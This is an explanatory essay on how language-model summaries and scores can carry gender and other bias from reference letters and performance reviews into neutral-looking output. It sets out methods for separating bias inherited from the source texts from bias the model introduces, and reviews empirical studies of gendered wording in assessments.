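# How language models carry bias from human-written assessments into summaries and scores

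## What it means for a summary to launder bias

Much of what organisations know about people comes from professors' reference letters, managers' performance reviews, and doctors' and care workers' notes. Organisations now use large language models to summarise or score these texts. The original writers may have described some social groups in more doubtful or dismissive words than others. Critics say a model launders bias when it passes on those judgements in prose that looks neutral and no longer shows who made them.

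Take an invented reference letter:

> I supervised Anna for one summer, mostly by email, while our lab manager was on leave. She was pleasant and worked very hard, and the one deadline she missed may have been our fault, since I am not sure anyone told her the date had moved. I saw little of her independent analysis, though a colleague mentioned that she sometimes needed direction. I expect she would do well in a supportive team.

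And a one-line summary of the kind a model might return:

> Pleasant, hard-working researcher who has missed deadlines, needs direction and would suit a supportive team.

Each phrase in that line has some basis in the letter, yet someone who read only the line would judge Anna differently. The line keeps the adjectives almost unchanged but leaves out the author, who knew Anna for one summer, mostly by email. It also leaves out the colleague whose passing remark is the only basis for "needs direction". It drops the hedges ("may have been", "sometimes", "I expect") and the moved date, and it turns one missed deadline into several. It omits the supervisor's admission of having seen little of Anna's analysis, so the reader can't tell that the letter contains no first-hand assessment of it.

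Those adjectives may be coded language, which is wording that conveys a judgement tied to a social group without naming the group. "Pleasant and hard-working" is coded if letter writers use it for women and use "brilliant" for men with similar records. A proxy term is a word or phrase that statistically signals a person's group even when names and pronouns are removed, whether or not it conveys a judgement. For example, a performance review that mentions coaching the netball team probably describes a woman. Grammar can also signal a person's group. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cites a 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that language models make racist associations from African American dialect even when nobody has mentioned race, so a note that quotes a patient word for word may signal the patient's race without the writer intending it. Stigmatizing language is wording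 in clinical or care records that doubts, blames or demeans the patient, such as "claims her pain is ten out of ten" where "reports" would do. How often writers use these kinds of language is an empirical question.

### From letter to summary

Summarizing programs come in two basic designs, which Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, set out formally. An extractive program gives every sentence of the source a label, 1 for keep or 0 for drop, and prints the sentences it has kept. An abstractive program writes new text. Large language models normally work in the second way, one word (or piece of a word) at a time. Given the source text $D$ and the words written so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next word,

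$$p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, D),$$

adds a likely one, and repeats. The result selects from the letter, compresses it and rewords it, but these are descriptions of how the output differs from the input. The model has no separate selecting part that someone could inspect.

A summary can leave out a judgement or the evidence that would temper it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, split news interviews and product reviews into thirds and measured which third each summary most resembled. In 4.0% to 7.6% of cases, the summary was markedly closer to the opening than to the middle. The effect was small, and the four models tested were older and mostly small. A lean towards the opening would help Anna, whose supervisor put the caveat about one summer in the first sentence, but it would hurt a candidate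 if the writer saved the evidence for the middle paragraph.

The same team classified the sentiment of each text before and after summarizing and found that it changed in about a fifth of cases, mostly to or from neutral. In news interviews, the models turned 8.9% to 13.1% of all items from negative to neutral, and 7.3% to 8.6% from neutral to negative. So a summary can remove a negative judgment as well as pass it on. Omission and emphasis also give a text its framing, the slant it puts on facts. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that news summaries from 27 models often had higher rates of framing than summaries written by people.

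Copying whole sentences does not solve this. Extractive summaries, which Zhang and colleagues call "inherently faithful", preserve the wording but can omit context. A program that kept only the third sentence of Anna's letter would reproduce the colleague's remark exactly but leave out the detail about the one summer by email.

Rewording can turn a hedge into a statement of fact. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly, though on other kinds of text. Five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, without knowing which version was the original, then judged which expressed more certainty. Its judgments matched the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average annotator's did. Expressed certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of rewrites, depending on model and task, and most models raised it 1.5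 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease among several possible explanations for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

It is hard to say how much of this would happen to a reference letter. On whole documents the rates were far lower, at 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts and only 2% to 5% of sentences in radiology reports, though people have not yet properly validated the method used. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may alter observations about one patient less than general claims that resemble their training data, and a letter about one person is more like the radiology report. But the document method compares only claims that have a counterpart in the output, so it can miss the loss of a caveat that sits in its own sentence, like "I saw little of her independent analysis". Repetition makes the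 problem worse, which matters for care records that staff summarize again at each handover. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% had become more certain after one round and 40% after five.

Belem and colleagues found that differences in length did not fully explain the effect, even though hedges are easy to cut when space is short. Asking for caution helps only partly. Adding an explicit instruction to preserve certainty to two other instructions roughly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty for science sentences, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

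The writer's voice is also lost. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays with expert feedback and asked for various kinds of edit. Even when they asked only for grammar corrections, the edits changed the meaning. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons"; the grammar edit reversed this, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The models also removed colloquialisms and anecdotes, which help a reader recognise an opinion as one particular person's.

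### From letter to score

A score contains none of the letter's words, so coded wording can carry over only by raising or lowering the number. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) distinguishes three ways to get that number. A program can measure how closely the text resembles a reference text in the model's internal representation, use the probability that the model assigns to the text, or prompt the model to write a mark. The third is the most familiar. With a prompt printed in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), the model writes detailed feedback against a rubric (a written set of marking criteria) and then gives a whole number from 0 to 4. The feedback is part of the text the model is continuing when it produces the number, so if the feedback restates a hedge as a firmer criticism, that can lower the mark.

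Hedges can also affect a score more directly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a test in which models marked answers to factual questions, with and without phrases such as "I'm not sure". Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of correct answers when they were stated plainly and 47.8% when they were hedged. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the rate fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. Hedges did not sway human markers. These are old models, and marking factual answers is very different from judging people. In a letter, the error could raise or lower the score, because a supervisor may hedge either praise or criticism.

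More careful scoring methods make the model show its evidence. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, turn a rubric into a fixed checklist, and the model marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites the passage it relied on. For a trait with $n$ items and decisions $d_j$, the program computes

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j d_j}{2n}$$

and stretches the result to the marking scale. Suppose the trait is independence and the scale runs from 1 to 5. Anna might get 0 for original analysis, because her supervisor saw little of it, 0 for working without direction and 1 for meeting deadlines. Then $\mu = 1/6$, which maps to $1 + 4/6 \approx 1.7$ and rounds to 2. Her supervisor's lack of knowledge has become a low mark.

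A final step adjusts the raw marks to match 200 human-scored examples. On student essays, with GPT-4o as the marker, the whole method raised agreement with human scores from 0.44 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. That is progress for many purposes, but checking a citation against the letter only confirms that the letter contains the words "needed direction", not that they were fair. If the human scorers marked one group down, a program fitted to their scores will learn to do the same.

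### The laundering comparison

The phrase "money laundering for bias" appears to go back to 26 June 2016, when the programmer Maciej Cegłowski used it on a panel at a conference of social scientists in Berkeley, though someone may have used it earlier. He published the text as Idle Words' *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016). "Machine learning is like money laundering for bias," he said, describing it as a clean apparatus that gives the existing order "the aura of logical inevitability". The sociologist Kieran Healy, a fellow panellist, confirms the occasion in *SASE Panel on The Moral Economy of Technology* (2016). By October the phrase was attached to another of Cegłowski's talks, at the Library of Congress, which Durusau (2016), in *Deep-Fried Data […money laundering for bias…]* passed on to readers. A later, blunter version, which Willison (2019) reposted, claims that lenders who dislike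 anti-discrimination rules adopt machine learning as "a way to blame mathematical algorithms".

Cegłowski never spelled out the comparison to money laundering, but Rubel, Castro and Pham partly do in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. A money launderer mixes illicit cash with the takings of a legitimate business until nobody can tell them apart. In what they call agency laundering, someone responsible for a decision brings in a process that helps cause the result and credits that process with a quality such as neutrality or reliability. Doing so obscures how far their own choices produced the result, and so they fail to account for it. Their examples include the Houston school district, which dismissed teachers based on scores from a proprietary statistical system. The district could cite the scores as its reason, and the teachers had no way to check them.

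In Anna's case, the comparison with money laundering has three parts. The summary keeps the judgement ("needs direction"), drops its origin (a colleague's remark, at second hand), and makes it look neutral by stating it in the same even prose as the plain facts. The comparison is imperfect, because dirty cash is hard to spend until someone launders it, whereas a selection committee could always have acted on the original letter. But the summary removes the information the committee would need to discount the judgement. No one has to intend this result. Rubel and colleagues use a separate word, masking, for the deliberate use of an algorithm to hide discrimination, and an employer who buys a summarizing tool to save time is not doing that.

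Cegłowski was also talking about systems that learn bias from their training data. With a summary, much of the bias may come from the document the model is given at the time of use, so even a model trained on unbiased data could pass it on. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories that help distinguish these sources of bias. As OECS describes them, preexisting bias has its roots in social institutions and practices, technical bias arises from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use.

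All three could affect Anna. If supervisors habitually write "pleasant" about women and "brilliant" about men, that is preexisting bias. If a one-line limit cuts qualifying remarks that women's letters happen to need more, that is technical bias. Emergent bias would appear if a committee, in a busy year, read only the output of a tool built to help it navigate long letters. The categories sort bias by origin, but they don't by themselves measure how much of a group difference in the output comes from the source texts and how much the model introduces. They do help guard against the slogan "bias in, bias out", which OECS lists among the field's myths because it attributes all bias to the data.

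### Three conditions

For a summary or a score to launder bias against a group, three things have to be true:

1. Source texts about comparable people differ by group.
2. The model carries that difference into its output.
3. Someone relies on the output in making a decision.

Anna's letter alone cannot establish bias in the source texts, because she may in fact need direction. This kind of bias shows only across many letters about people with similar records, since differences in wording might otherwise reflect differences in performance.

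A model's general tendency to turn hedged statements into flat ones does not show whether it carries this difference into its summaries. If writers put one hedged criticism in 100 of 1,000 letters about men and in 200 of 1,000 letters about women, and a model drops half of the hedges regardless of sex, the summaries will contain 50 flat criticisms of men and 100 of women, where the letters contained none. The model would have treated both groups alike and still produced a new gap in flat criticism. If it had instead omitted half of the criticisms, the gap in criticism of any kind would have shrunk from 100 to 50. Whether a gap grows or shrinks depends on what the model does to the wording in which the groups differ, so researchers have to measure this on letters, reviews and notes. Results from radiology sentences and product reviews can only suggest what to look for.

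Of the conditions for laundering, researchers most often take reliance for granted. Alessa and colleagues explicitly assume that a change of framing affects the reader. A committee member who reads the summary and then opens the letter can find the summer, the emails and the moved deadline, and the laundering fails. But one who reads forty summaries in an afternoon probably won't open many letters. Scores may have no reader. If software rejects every candidate who scores below 3, Anna is rejected for her 2 on independence before anyone reads her supervisor's letter.

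## Separating inherited bias from introduced bias

Suppose an organisation finds more doubt in summaries of women's reference letters than in summaries of men's. The letters may already have contained more doubt, the model may have reacted to the women's names, or both. Anyone with access to the model can measure how much each contributes by running it again on the same letter with a different name at the top.

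### The two parts

Write $f(\text{text}, \text{label})$ for a model's average output on a set of texts under a stated group. The output might be the percentage of summaries that contain a doubtful phrase, or the mean mark out of 5. The label is whatever states the group, such as a name, pronoun or title. For groups A and B,

$$f(\text{text}_A, \text{label}_A) - f(\text{text}_B, \text{label}_B) = \underbrace{[f(\text{text}_A, \text{label}_A) - f(\text{text}_A, \text{label}_B)]}_{\text{introduced}} + \underbrace{[f(\text{text}_A, \text{label}_B) - f(\text{text}_B, \text{label}_B)]}_{\text{inherited}}$$

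The term $f(\text{text}_A, \text{label}_B)$ is the model's output for group A's texts when they carry group B's names. The formula subtracts this term once and adds it once, so the two parts always sum to the whole gap. Amplification is the inherited part divided by the gap in the source texts, with both measured the same way. A value above 1 means the model widened that gap.

In an invented example, doubtful phrases occur in 30% of letters about women and 20% of letters about men. In the model's summaries of those letters, the figures are 36% and 18%. When the model summarizes the letters about women again, this time relabeled as letters about men, 32% of the new summaries contain doubtful phrases. Of the original 18-point gap between the summaries, 36 − 32 = 4 points are therefore introduced bias and 32 − 18 = 14 points are inherited bias. The gap between the letters was 10 points, so amplification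 is 14/10 = 1.4.

If the summaries of women's letters under their own names came out at 28%, with the other numbers unchanged, inherited bias would still be 14 points, but introduced bias would be −4, because the model would treat a letter slightly better when it carried a woman's name. The gap in the summaries would be 10 points, the same as in the letters, so someone who compared only letters with summaries would conclude that the model had changed nothing. Negative values do occur in practice. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran a group-swap test on hiring models and found that they slightly favoured women and non-White candidates.

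These are working definitions, and other researchers use the same words differently. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) calls bias "data-inherited" when it matches word frequencies in a body of clinical text, not in a document the model is summarizing. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated marking of English-language learners' answers, defines amplification as the gap in the model's marks minus the gap in its training data.

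The ratio has two practical problems. First, summaries are short, so they contain fewer phrases of every kind. Suppose the rates fell from 30% and 20% in the letters to 12% and 6% in the summaries, with no introduced bias. Amplification would be only 0.6, yet a woman's summary would be twice as likely as a man's to contain doubt, compared with one and a half times as likely for the letters. A careful study would report both figures. Second, a letter has no mark out of 5. The split still works for scores, but amplification has no denominator unless human readers first mark the same letters.

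### Why comparing outputs is not enough

In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) showed how easily a measure can confuse inherited bias with introduced bias. They wrote four crude summarizing programs whose biases they knew in advance and ran them on news articles, in which most gendered words were male. One program picked three sentences at random, and another took the first three. A third took six sentences from articles about sport, one from articles about family and three from the rest. The fourth was deliberately sexist and chose the sentences with the most male words in sports articles and the most female words in family articles.

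Steen and Markert first measured bias against an equal split of male and female words. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the sexist program appeared the least biased of the four, scoring 0.02, where 0 is unbiased. Random selection scored 0.15. When they measured against the gender balance of the articles instead, random selection fell to 0.02 and the sexist program rose to 0.10, but the topic-based program scored 0.14 even though it ignored gender.

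Steen and Markert concluded that the topic program's score reflected a correlation in the articles, not a bias in the algorithm. Under the working definition used here, the program's introduced bias is zero, because swapping names would not change how many sentences it took. But its rule gives more space to the articles that mention fewer women, which counts as amplification. To test real models, Steen and Markert swapped names, pronouns and titles inside real articles.

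### The same split in economics

Economists have divided wage gaps in this way since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version of the method. They estimate separately for men and for women how much each characteristic, such as a degree or a year of experience, adds to pay. If $\bar X$ is a group's average characteristics and $\hat\beta$ is what each one earns, then

$$\bar Y_m - \bar Y_f = (\bar X_m - \bar X_f)'\hat\beta_m + \bar X_f'(\hat\beta_m - \hat\beta_f).$$

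A wage decomposition splits the pay gap between two groups into an "explained" part, due to different characteristics, and an "unexplained" part, due to different rewards for the same characteristics. *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca, 2009) gives the example of American professors, whose gender pay gap was 26.6 log points (roughly a quarter). Qualifications explained 17.6 points and left 9.0 unexplained. If the texts stand in for the characteristics and the labels for the pay rules, inherited bias corresponds to the explained part and introduced bias to the unexplained part.

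The comparison breaks down in two places, and the first favors people who study models. An economist cannot rerun a woman's career as a man's and has to estimate the missing quantity with a regression, whereas a researcher can change the name in a language model's input and run it again. Jann (2008) warns in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* that the unexplained part of the regression result also includes the effect of any relevant characteristic that nobody recorded.

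In wage studies, researchers usually suspect that the unexplained part of a gap is unfair. With laundered bias, the part that differences in the texts "explain" is just as suspect. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) build a general theory around this point in *Systemic Discrimination*. They call a decision-maker's reaction to group membership itself direct discrimination, and the disparity that arises through biased information systemic discrimination.

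A later version of the paper, by Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), applies the split to reference letters, though with human readers. A language model wrote letters from résumés that were identical except for a man's or woman's name, and the letters differed in tone. Each of 296 hiring managers rated candidates from one of three sets: men with letters written for men, women with those same letters after a change of name and pronouns, and women with letters written for women. Changing only the name and pronouns made no significant difference. Nearly all of the gap in the managers' hiring ratings came from the wording of the letters.

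### Which letters to relabel

The split between introduced and inherited bias can depend on which letters are relabelled. In the invented example, someone relabelled the women's letters. Suppose they had instead put women's names on the men's letters, and the model put doubtful phrases in 19% of the summaries of those letters. With the same model and the same letters, introduced bias would be 19 − 18 = 1 point, inherited bias would be 36 − 19 = 17 points, and amplification would be 1.7 instead of 1.4.

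The two answers differ because a woman's name adds 4 points to women's letters but only 1 point to men's. Perhaps the name affects the model more when the letter already contains some doubt. Jann describes a threefold version of the wage decomposition that reports this interaction between name and letter separately. Here it would give 14 points for the letters, 1 for the name and 3 for the interaction. Bohren and colleagues also offer the average of the two orders, which here is 2.5 points of introduced bias and 15.5 of inherited bias.

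The choice of order can even change the sign of the estimated bias. If the relabelled men's letters had come out at 16%, one order would show the model penalising women's names by 4 points and the other would show it favouring them by 2. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) studied such reversals in the economists' method and found that small samples and badly specified models do not fully account for them. It seems safest to run every letter under both labels and report all four averages.

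Another option is to run the letters through the model without a label. Economists do something similar when they compare both groups' pay with an assumed non-discriminatory pay rule, which lets them separate favouritism towards one group from a penalty on the other. But a letter can still reveal gender after the name is removed.

### When the text gives the group away

After "Anna" is changed to "Adam", the letter still mentions the netball team. A model may infer the group from proxy terms like this one and respond to that instead of the name. A model that ignored names but added doubt whenever a text seemed to describe a woman would produce 36% from women's letters under either label. The group-swap test would show no introduced bias, and all 18 points would count as inherited, even though the model was responding to gender. Group-swap tests therefore tend to understate introduced bias.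 Removing the proxy terms would only partly help, since coaching a netball team is also a fact about Anna that a selection committee might want to know.

A model can also be worse at interpreting some people's language. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared summaries of interviews about people's lives with the interviews themselves. The overlap in words was similar across groups, but with one model, Qwen-7B, the match in meaning was significantly lower for Black men than for every other group. The study cites earlier evidence that models interpret White Mainstream English better. If that is the cause, the fault lies in the model, but the split between inherited and introduced bias would still count the effect as inherited because it arises from differences between the texts.

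Even when the group-swap test correctly finds no difference, that result covers only the outputs tested. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined a signal inside several models that tracks how expert a user is. Gender, race and socioeconomic status shifted that signal even where the models' answers showed no disparity, and altering the signal directly could change behaviour in a hiring task. A different prompt might reveal a disparity that the tested one did not, though their experiments don't show how often that happens.

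### What a count of doubtful phrases misses

A summary can make a person look worse by omitting praise, even if it adds no doubtful phrases. Suppose two letters, one about a man and one about a woman, each contain four compliments and one criticism. The model's summary of the man's letter keeps three compliments and the criticism, while its summary of the woman's keeps one compliment and the criticism. Counting doubtful phrases would show no difference between the summaries. *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity* (2023) defines a summary as biased when it concentrates on certain opinions at the expense of the range in the source, a definition that would catch this problem.

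A model summarizing an assessment could plausibly drop some of its praise. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), swapping the stated age, gender or background made almost no difference to summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but both models often wrote summaries that were more neutral in sentiment than the originals. Making summaries more neutral in this way most disadvantages whichever group had the warmer letters.

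The count can also improve when a summary becomes harsher. If a model turns "she sometimes needed direction, I think" into "needs direction", a lexicon that counts "I think" as a sign of doubt will show less doubt. Anyone who distinguishes inherited from introduced bias has to choose a measure first, and should probably track praise, criticism and hedges separately.

### What counts as a comparable person

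The calculation does not control for the records of the women and men in the letters, so some of the 14 inherited points might reflect real differences that the letters described accurately.

Bohren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical clinic in which a nurse writes up each patient's history and a doctor then decides whether to recommend cancer screening. One economist gives doctors identical files and finds that they recommend screening slightly less often for white patients. Another has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that doctors recommend screening more often for white patients, because the nurse records their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients who turn out to have the same cancer status and finds a much larger gap against Black patients, who less often know their family's medical history. All three economists are correct,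 but they chose different points at which to treat two patients as equal.

A group-swap test on finished notes changes only the patient's group, just as the economist compares identical files. It can therefore detect bias the model introduces, but not bias the nurse has already written into the notes. To measure the nurse's contribution, a researcher has to start from the patient histories behind the notes. The same approach for reference letters would start from the candidates' research records, and someone would have to decide which records count as similar.

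### Faithful or fair

Coded phrases can be true. Anna may really have needed direction, and a note that a patient "refuses" medication gives the next nurse important information, even if the verb is unkind. Softening the judgement in a summary may therefore hide a fact, though reproducing the source accurately may pass on an unfair judgement.

Steen and Markert favour faithfulness, provided the summarizer does not amplify bias. They argue that requiring equal results for all groups would force a model to counteract biases in the source, and so to represent the source less faithfully. Another reason to favour faithfulness is that the model has only the letter, so it cannot tell a biased doubt from a well-founded one. If it routinely tones down doubts in women's letters, it makes a judgement about Anna that no reader can see or challenge, which is what critics of laundering object to.

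The case for fairness begins with what the reader wants to learn. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* observes that a measurement can be biased only as a measure of something else. The hiring committee wants to learn about Anna, and an accurate summary of her reference letter may still misrepresent her. The article describes two assumptions that Sorelle Friedler and colleagues identified in research on fair algorithms. One is that the recorded data reflect people reasonably well. The other is that groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so differences in the data come from skewed recording. Someone who applies the second assumption to reference letters will think a faithful summary reproduces the letters' distortions. But this is a strong assumption, because unequal schooling or opportunity can create real differences between groups. The article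 argues that it is odd to fight inequality by having an algorithm assume inequality doesn't exist.

A faithful summary of a biased assessment does little harm if readers can correct for the bias themselves. Bohren and colleagues tested whether people do this, using a counting task in which they randomly assigned workers to two groups. Reported results were too high on average in one group and too low in the other. People who saw these results and knew about the distortion corrected for only part of it. Others saw only the first readers' estimates, much as a committee member sees only a summary, and made no significant correction even though they also knew how the distortion arose. An abstract task differs greatly from a selection committee's work, but the result is evidence against leaving the correction entirely to readers.

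Correction by a reader or a model also can't supply information that a letter lacks. If letters about women are merely harsher, someone who knows by how much can allow for it. But if they contain less information, as Anna's does because her supervisor worked with her by email for one summer, the committee would need another letter to learn what the supervisor never saw.

For summaries, faithfulness and fairness often conflict less than they seem to. Much of the harm to Anna came from leaving context out of the one-line version, and keeping it would have made the summary both more faithful and fairer. The two aims still conflict when the writer's own firm, first-hand judgement is biased. In that case, it seems better to attribute the judgement to the writer by name than to rewrite it. Scores are harder to defend as faithful, because a mark of 2 for independence is presented as a measure of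 Anna herself and cannot carry a caveat.

### Which design measures which part

Few studies measure everything needed to separate inherited bias from introduced bias. A wording test measures how strongly a phrase changes the output, but the inherited part also depends on how often the phrase occurs in each group's texts. If a doubtful phrase lowers a mark by half a point and the share of letters containing it is 10 percentage points higher for women than for men, it should contribute about 0.05 points to the average gap. Adding up such effects can miss much of the gap. When Bohren and colleagues measured language about ability, leadership, standing out and agency in their letters, these measures accounted for almost none of the gap that whole letters had produced. Running complete texts from both groups captures combinations of wording that researchers did not list, but it does not identify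 which words caused the gap.

| Study design | What the researcher changes | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of source texts by group | Nothing | Gap in the source | What a model does with it |
| Comparison of source texts with outputs | Nothing | Gap in the source and gap in the output | How much of the output gap is introduced |
| Group-swap test | Only the stated group | Introduced part | Inherited part; reactions to proxy terms |
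| Wording test | Only the phrasing | Effect of particular wording | Size of the inherited part, without counts from real texts |
| Real texts from both groups, each run under both labels | Stated group, across both sets of texts | Introduced and inherited parts; amplification if the source gap is known | Whether the source gap is unfair; reactions to proxy terms |

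## What human-written assessments contain

A summary can inherit a group difference only if the source texts contain one. To find out whether they do, researchers collect letters, reviews or notes that people wrote as part of their jobs, and count how often certain kinds of wording appear for each group. The counts alone can't establish that a difference in wording reflects bias, since women whose letters emphasize hard work may have worked harder than the men. They also can't establish that biased wording affected whether anyone got a job, a bonus or a blood test.

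### Reference letters

Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2022), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, analysed the applications for entry-level posts that one British economics department received from 2017 to 2021. The applications included 11,846 letters by 5,655 writers about 3,721 candidates, 29% of them women. Because economists' letters are overwhelmingly positive, the researchers sorted expressions by the kind of praise they give rather than comparing positive words with negative ones. "Talent" and "creative" count as ability terms, "excellent" and "top" as standout terms, and "hardworking" and "diligent" as what earlier researchers called grindstone terms. Other categories cover research, teaching and citizenship, and recruitment prospects. Survey responses from 195 academic economists broadly matched this sorting. The main analysis used the last 200 words of each letter, where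 the writer sums up the candidate, and gave more weight to words that few letters contain.

Letters about women scored higher on grindstone terms than letters about men, by about 6% of a standard deviation, or 5% after controlling for publications, research field, the rank of the candidate's university and characteristics of the letter writer. They scored lower on research terms, by 4% to 5% of a standard deviation. Scores for ability and standout terms did not differ significantly overall.

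These gaps are small, and the one in grindstone language is too small for anyone to notice by reading a pile of letters. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter about a woman would contain more of this language than a randomly chosen letter about a man in about 52% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

The researchers also used software to find the words that best predicted a candidate's gender, after removing pronouns. "Hardworking", "determined", "pleasant person" and "shy" predicted women, and "thinker" and "creative" predicted men. Anna's invented supervisor, who called her pleasant and very hard-working, used words typical of letters about women. But many of the most predictive words were research topics, such as "health" for women and "finance" for men, which are proxy terms that express no judgement. Given one letter about a woman and one about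 a man, software using the selected words could identify the woman's letter roughly 74% of the time, far more often than it could using grindstone terms alone.

The most striking gender difference was in explicit positive signals about where the candidate could get a job, such as "a star candidate". About 24% of all letters contained one, but the probability was 3 percentage points lower for women. Negative signals appeared in 13% of letters and showed no significant gender difference, so counting only doubtful phrases would miss the gap in praise.

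Eberhardt and colleagues could not observe how hard anyone worked, so they could not test directly whether the women actually differed from the men. But the grindstone gap remained when they compared candidates from the same doctoral programme and cohort, and when they compared letters by the same writer, using the 18% of writers who had recommended both men and women. Women's choice of universities or referees therefore can't fully explain the gap.

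The gap in grindstone language was larger among writers who had recommended relatively few women, and those writers also used fewer ability terms for women. The gap was also larger in letters from referees other than the candidate's main adviser. If the women really had been more diligent, their main advisers, who knew them best, should have mentioned it most. The researchers think that less informed writers may rely on a stereotype, though they add that women may avoid referees who would describe them in this way. The most senior writers produced most of the grindstone gap.

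To investigate whether the wording mattered, the same team looked up where candidates found their first jobs. Among those who stayed in academia, a woman whose letter had one standard deviation more grindstone language was about 2.5 percentage points less likely to get a job at one of the 200 highest-ranked institutions. The association was negligible for men. The result fits the psychologist Virginia Valian's 1999 warning that calling a woman a hard worker can damn her with faint praise.

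The association doesn't establish that this language hurts candidates, however. A referee may write about diligence because the research is unremarkable, and a hiring committee would notice that anyway. Any effect would also be modest. Women's letters contained only about 0.06 standard deviations more of this language, so even if the whole association were causal, it would lower women's average chance of such a job by 0.06 × 2.5 = 0.15 percentage points. Women in this sample got jobs at more prestigious institutions than comparable men did. Letters mostly help candidates get interviews, and many other factors affect the outcome after that.

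Findings from other disciplines vary. Eberhardt and colleagues review a 2003 study by Trix and Psenka, who found that letters for women applying to medical faculties were shorter and contained more grindstone terms, which emphasise hard work. In a 2007 study of 277 chemistry applicants, Schmader and colleagues found more standout adjectives in letters about men. Other teams found that psychology letters about women contained more phrases that raise doubt. The economics letters showed no gender gap in length, standout adjectives or negative signals. The emphasis on women's hard work recurs across several fields, but most of the other differences seem to depend on the discipline, so an organisation that wants to know whether its own letters show these patterns will have to count the terms in them.

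### Performance reviews

Performance reviews often come with ratings, so researchers can examine how each description relates to the rating. Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020) did this in *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, using reviews from a Fortune 500 technology company. They coded 88 attributes of the language and distinguished "viewing", what managers notice and write down, from "valuing", how closely a description is associated with a high rating.

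*The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews* (Nittle, 2021), an account published by Stanford's business school, reports that managers were equally likely to credit men and women with technical ability, but saw women as too aggressive and men as too soft. Managers also valued some of the same descriptions differently for men and women, which is harder to detect from the text. "Taking charge" and being a visionary went with the highest ratings for men but not for women, and a remark that someone needed better technical skills went with lower ratings only for women.

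Comparing source texts would miss cases where managers value the same behaviour differently in men and women. Suppose managers write "takes charge" equally often about both, but the phrase raises men's ratings more. Neither the reviews nor a faithful summary of them would show a gap. A scoring program that gives fixed credit for leadership would treat the phrase the same way for everyone, but one that an organisation has fitted to past ratings could learn to give women less credit for it.

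Written comments can also be more favourable than the rating. Nittle reports that managers hesitated to criticise women openly and softened criticism with light praise, but gave them lower ratings than the comments implied. Criticism of men came as advice, such as which team to join to get promoted, while criticism of women was vaguer. A model given only the text might rate such a woman higher than her manager did. It would also have less advice to include in a summary.

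None of this shows that the words affected the ratings. Both reflect the manager's opinion of the employee, so a manager who privately thought a woman's leadership was weak could have written "takes charge" to be polite and still based her rating on that private opinion. The company also had no independent measure of performance for the researchers to check against. Correll and colleagues call their article a first step in examining how managers make sense of what employees do, which seems a fair description.

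A more recent study, *Gender stereotypes, language and performance* (Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues, 2026), points partly the opposite way. It examined 1,054 reviews of 164 assistant directors by 335 managers at an international services company with a stated commitment to equality. Linguists marked by hand every adjective and verb that was "agentive" (assertive, competitive, independent) or "communal" (cooperative, nurturing). The researchers preferred this to an automatic tool, which flagged 117 reviews as somewhat negative. When they checked the reviews it rated most negative, they found that those were not negative at all.

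Men's and women's reviews contained about the same share of agentive words, between 10% and 12%, regardless of who wrote them. But when a review contained 20 agentive words, a woman was about 7.5% more likely than a man to receive the top score, "outperforming", and the gap widened as the number of agentive words rose. Among men reviewed by women, those whose reviews contained more agentive language were less likely to receive the top score.

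These results are tentative. Each employee received one final score, so the 1,054 reviews cover only 164 outcomes, 53 of them for women. The difference in the association between agentive words and scores was significant only at the 10% level. After controlling for individual managers, sentiment and the share of women among a person's reviewers, the researchers downgraded the findings from significant to "suggestive". Employees also chose whom to ask for a review, which could have skewed the sample towards friendly reviewers, and nobody in the sample scored "not performing".

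The design has one advantage: the reviews were written before the final score was decided, so their wording could have influenced it. Managers settled the score at a meeting where they discussed the written evidence. But the managers who had written the reviews also attended and could speak for their candidates, so an apparent effect of agentive wording may be due to a reviewer's enthusiasm at the meeting.

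Reviews can also differ in how much information they contain. At the services company, male managers wrote an average of 100 words about a man and 91 about a woman, while female managers wrote 103 about a man and 124 about a woman. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Who gets feedback who gives it* summarises research by Laura Nelson and colleagues in which women were less likely than men to receive meaningful written evaluations, regardless of the supervisor's gender. If a model fills in a standard template for every employee, readers may not notice which reviews contained little information.

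### Clinical notes

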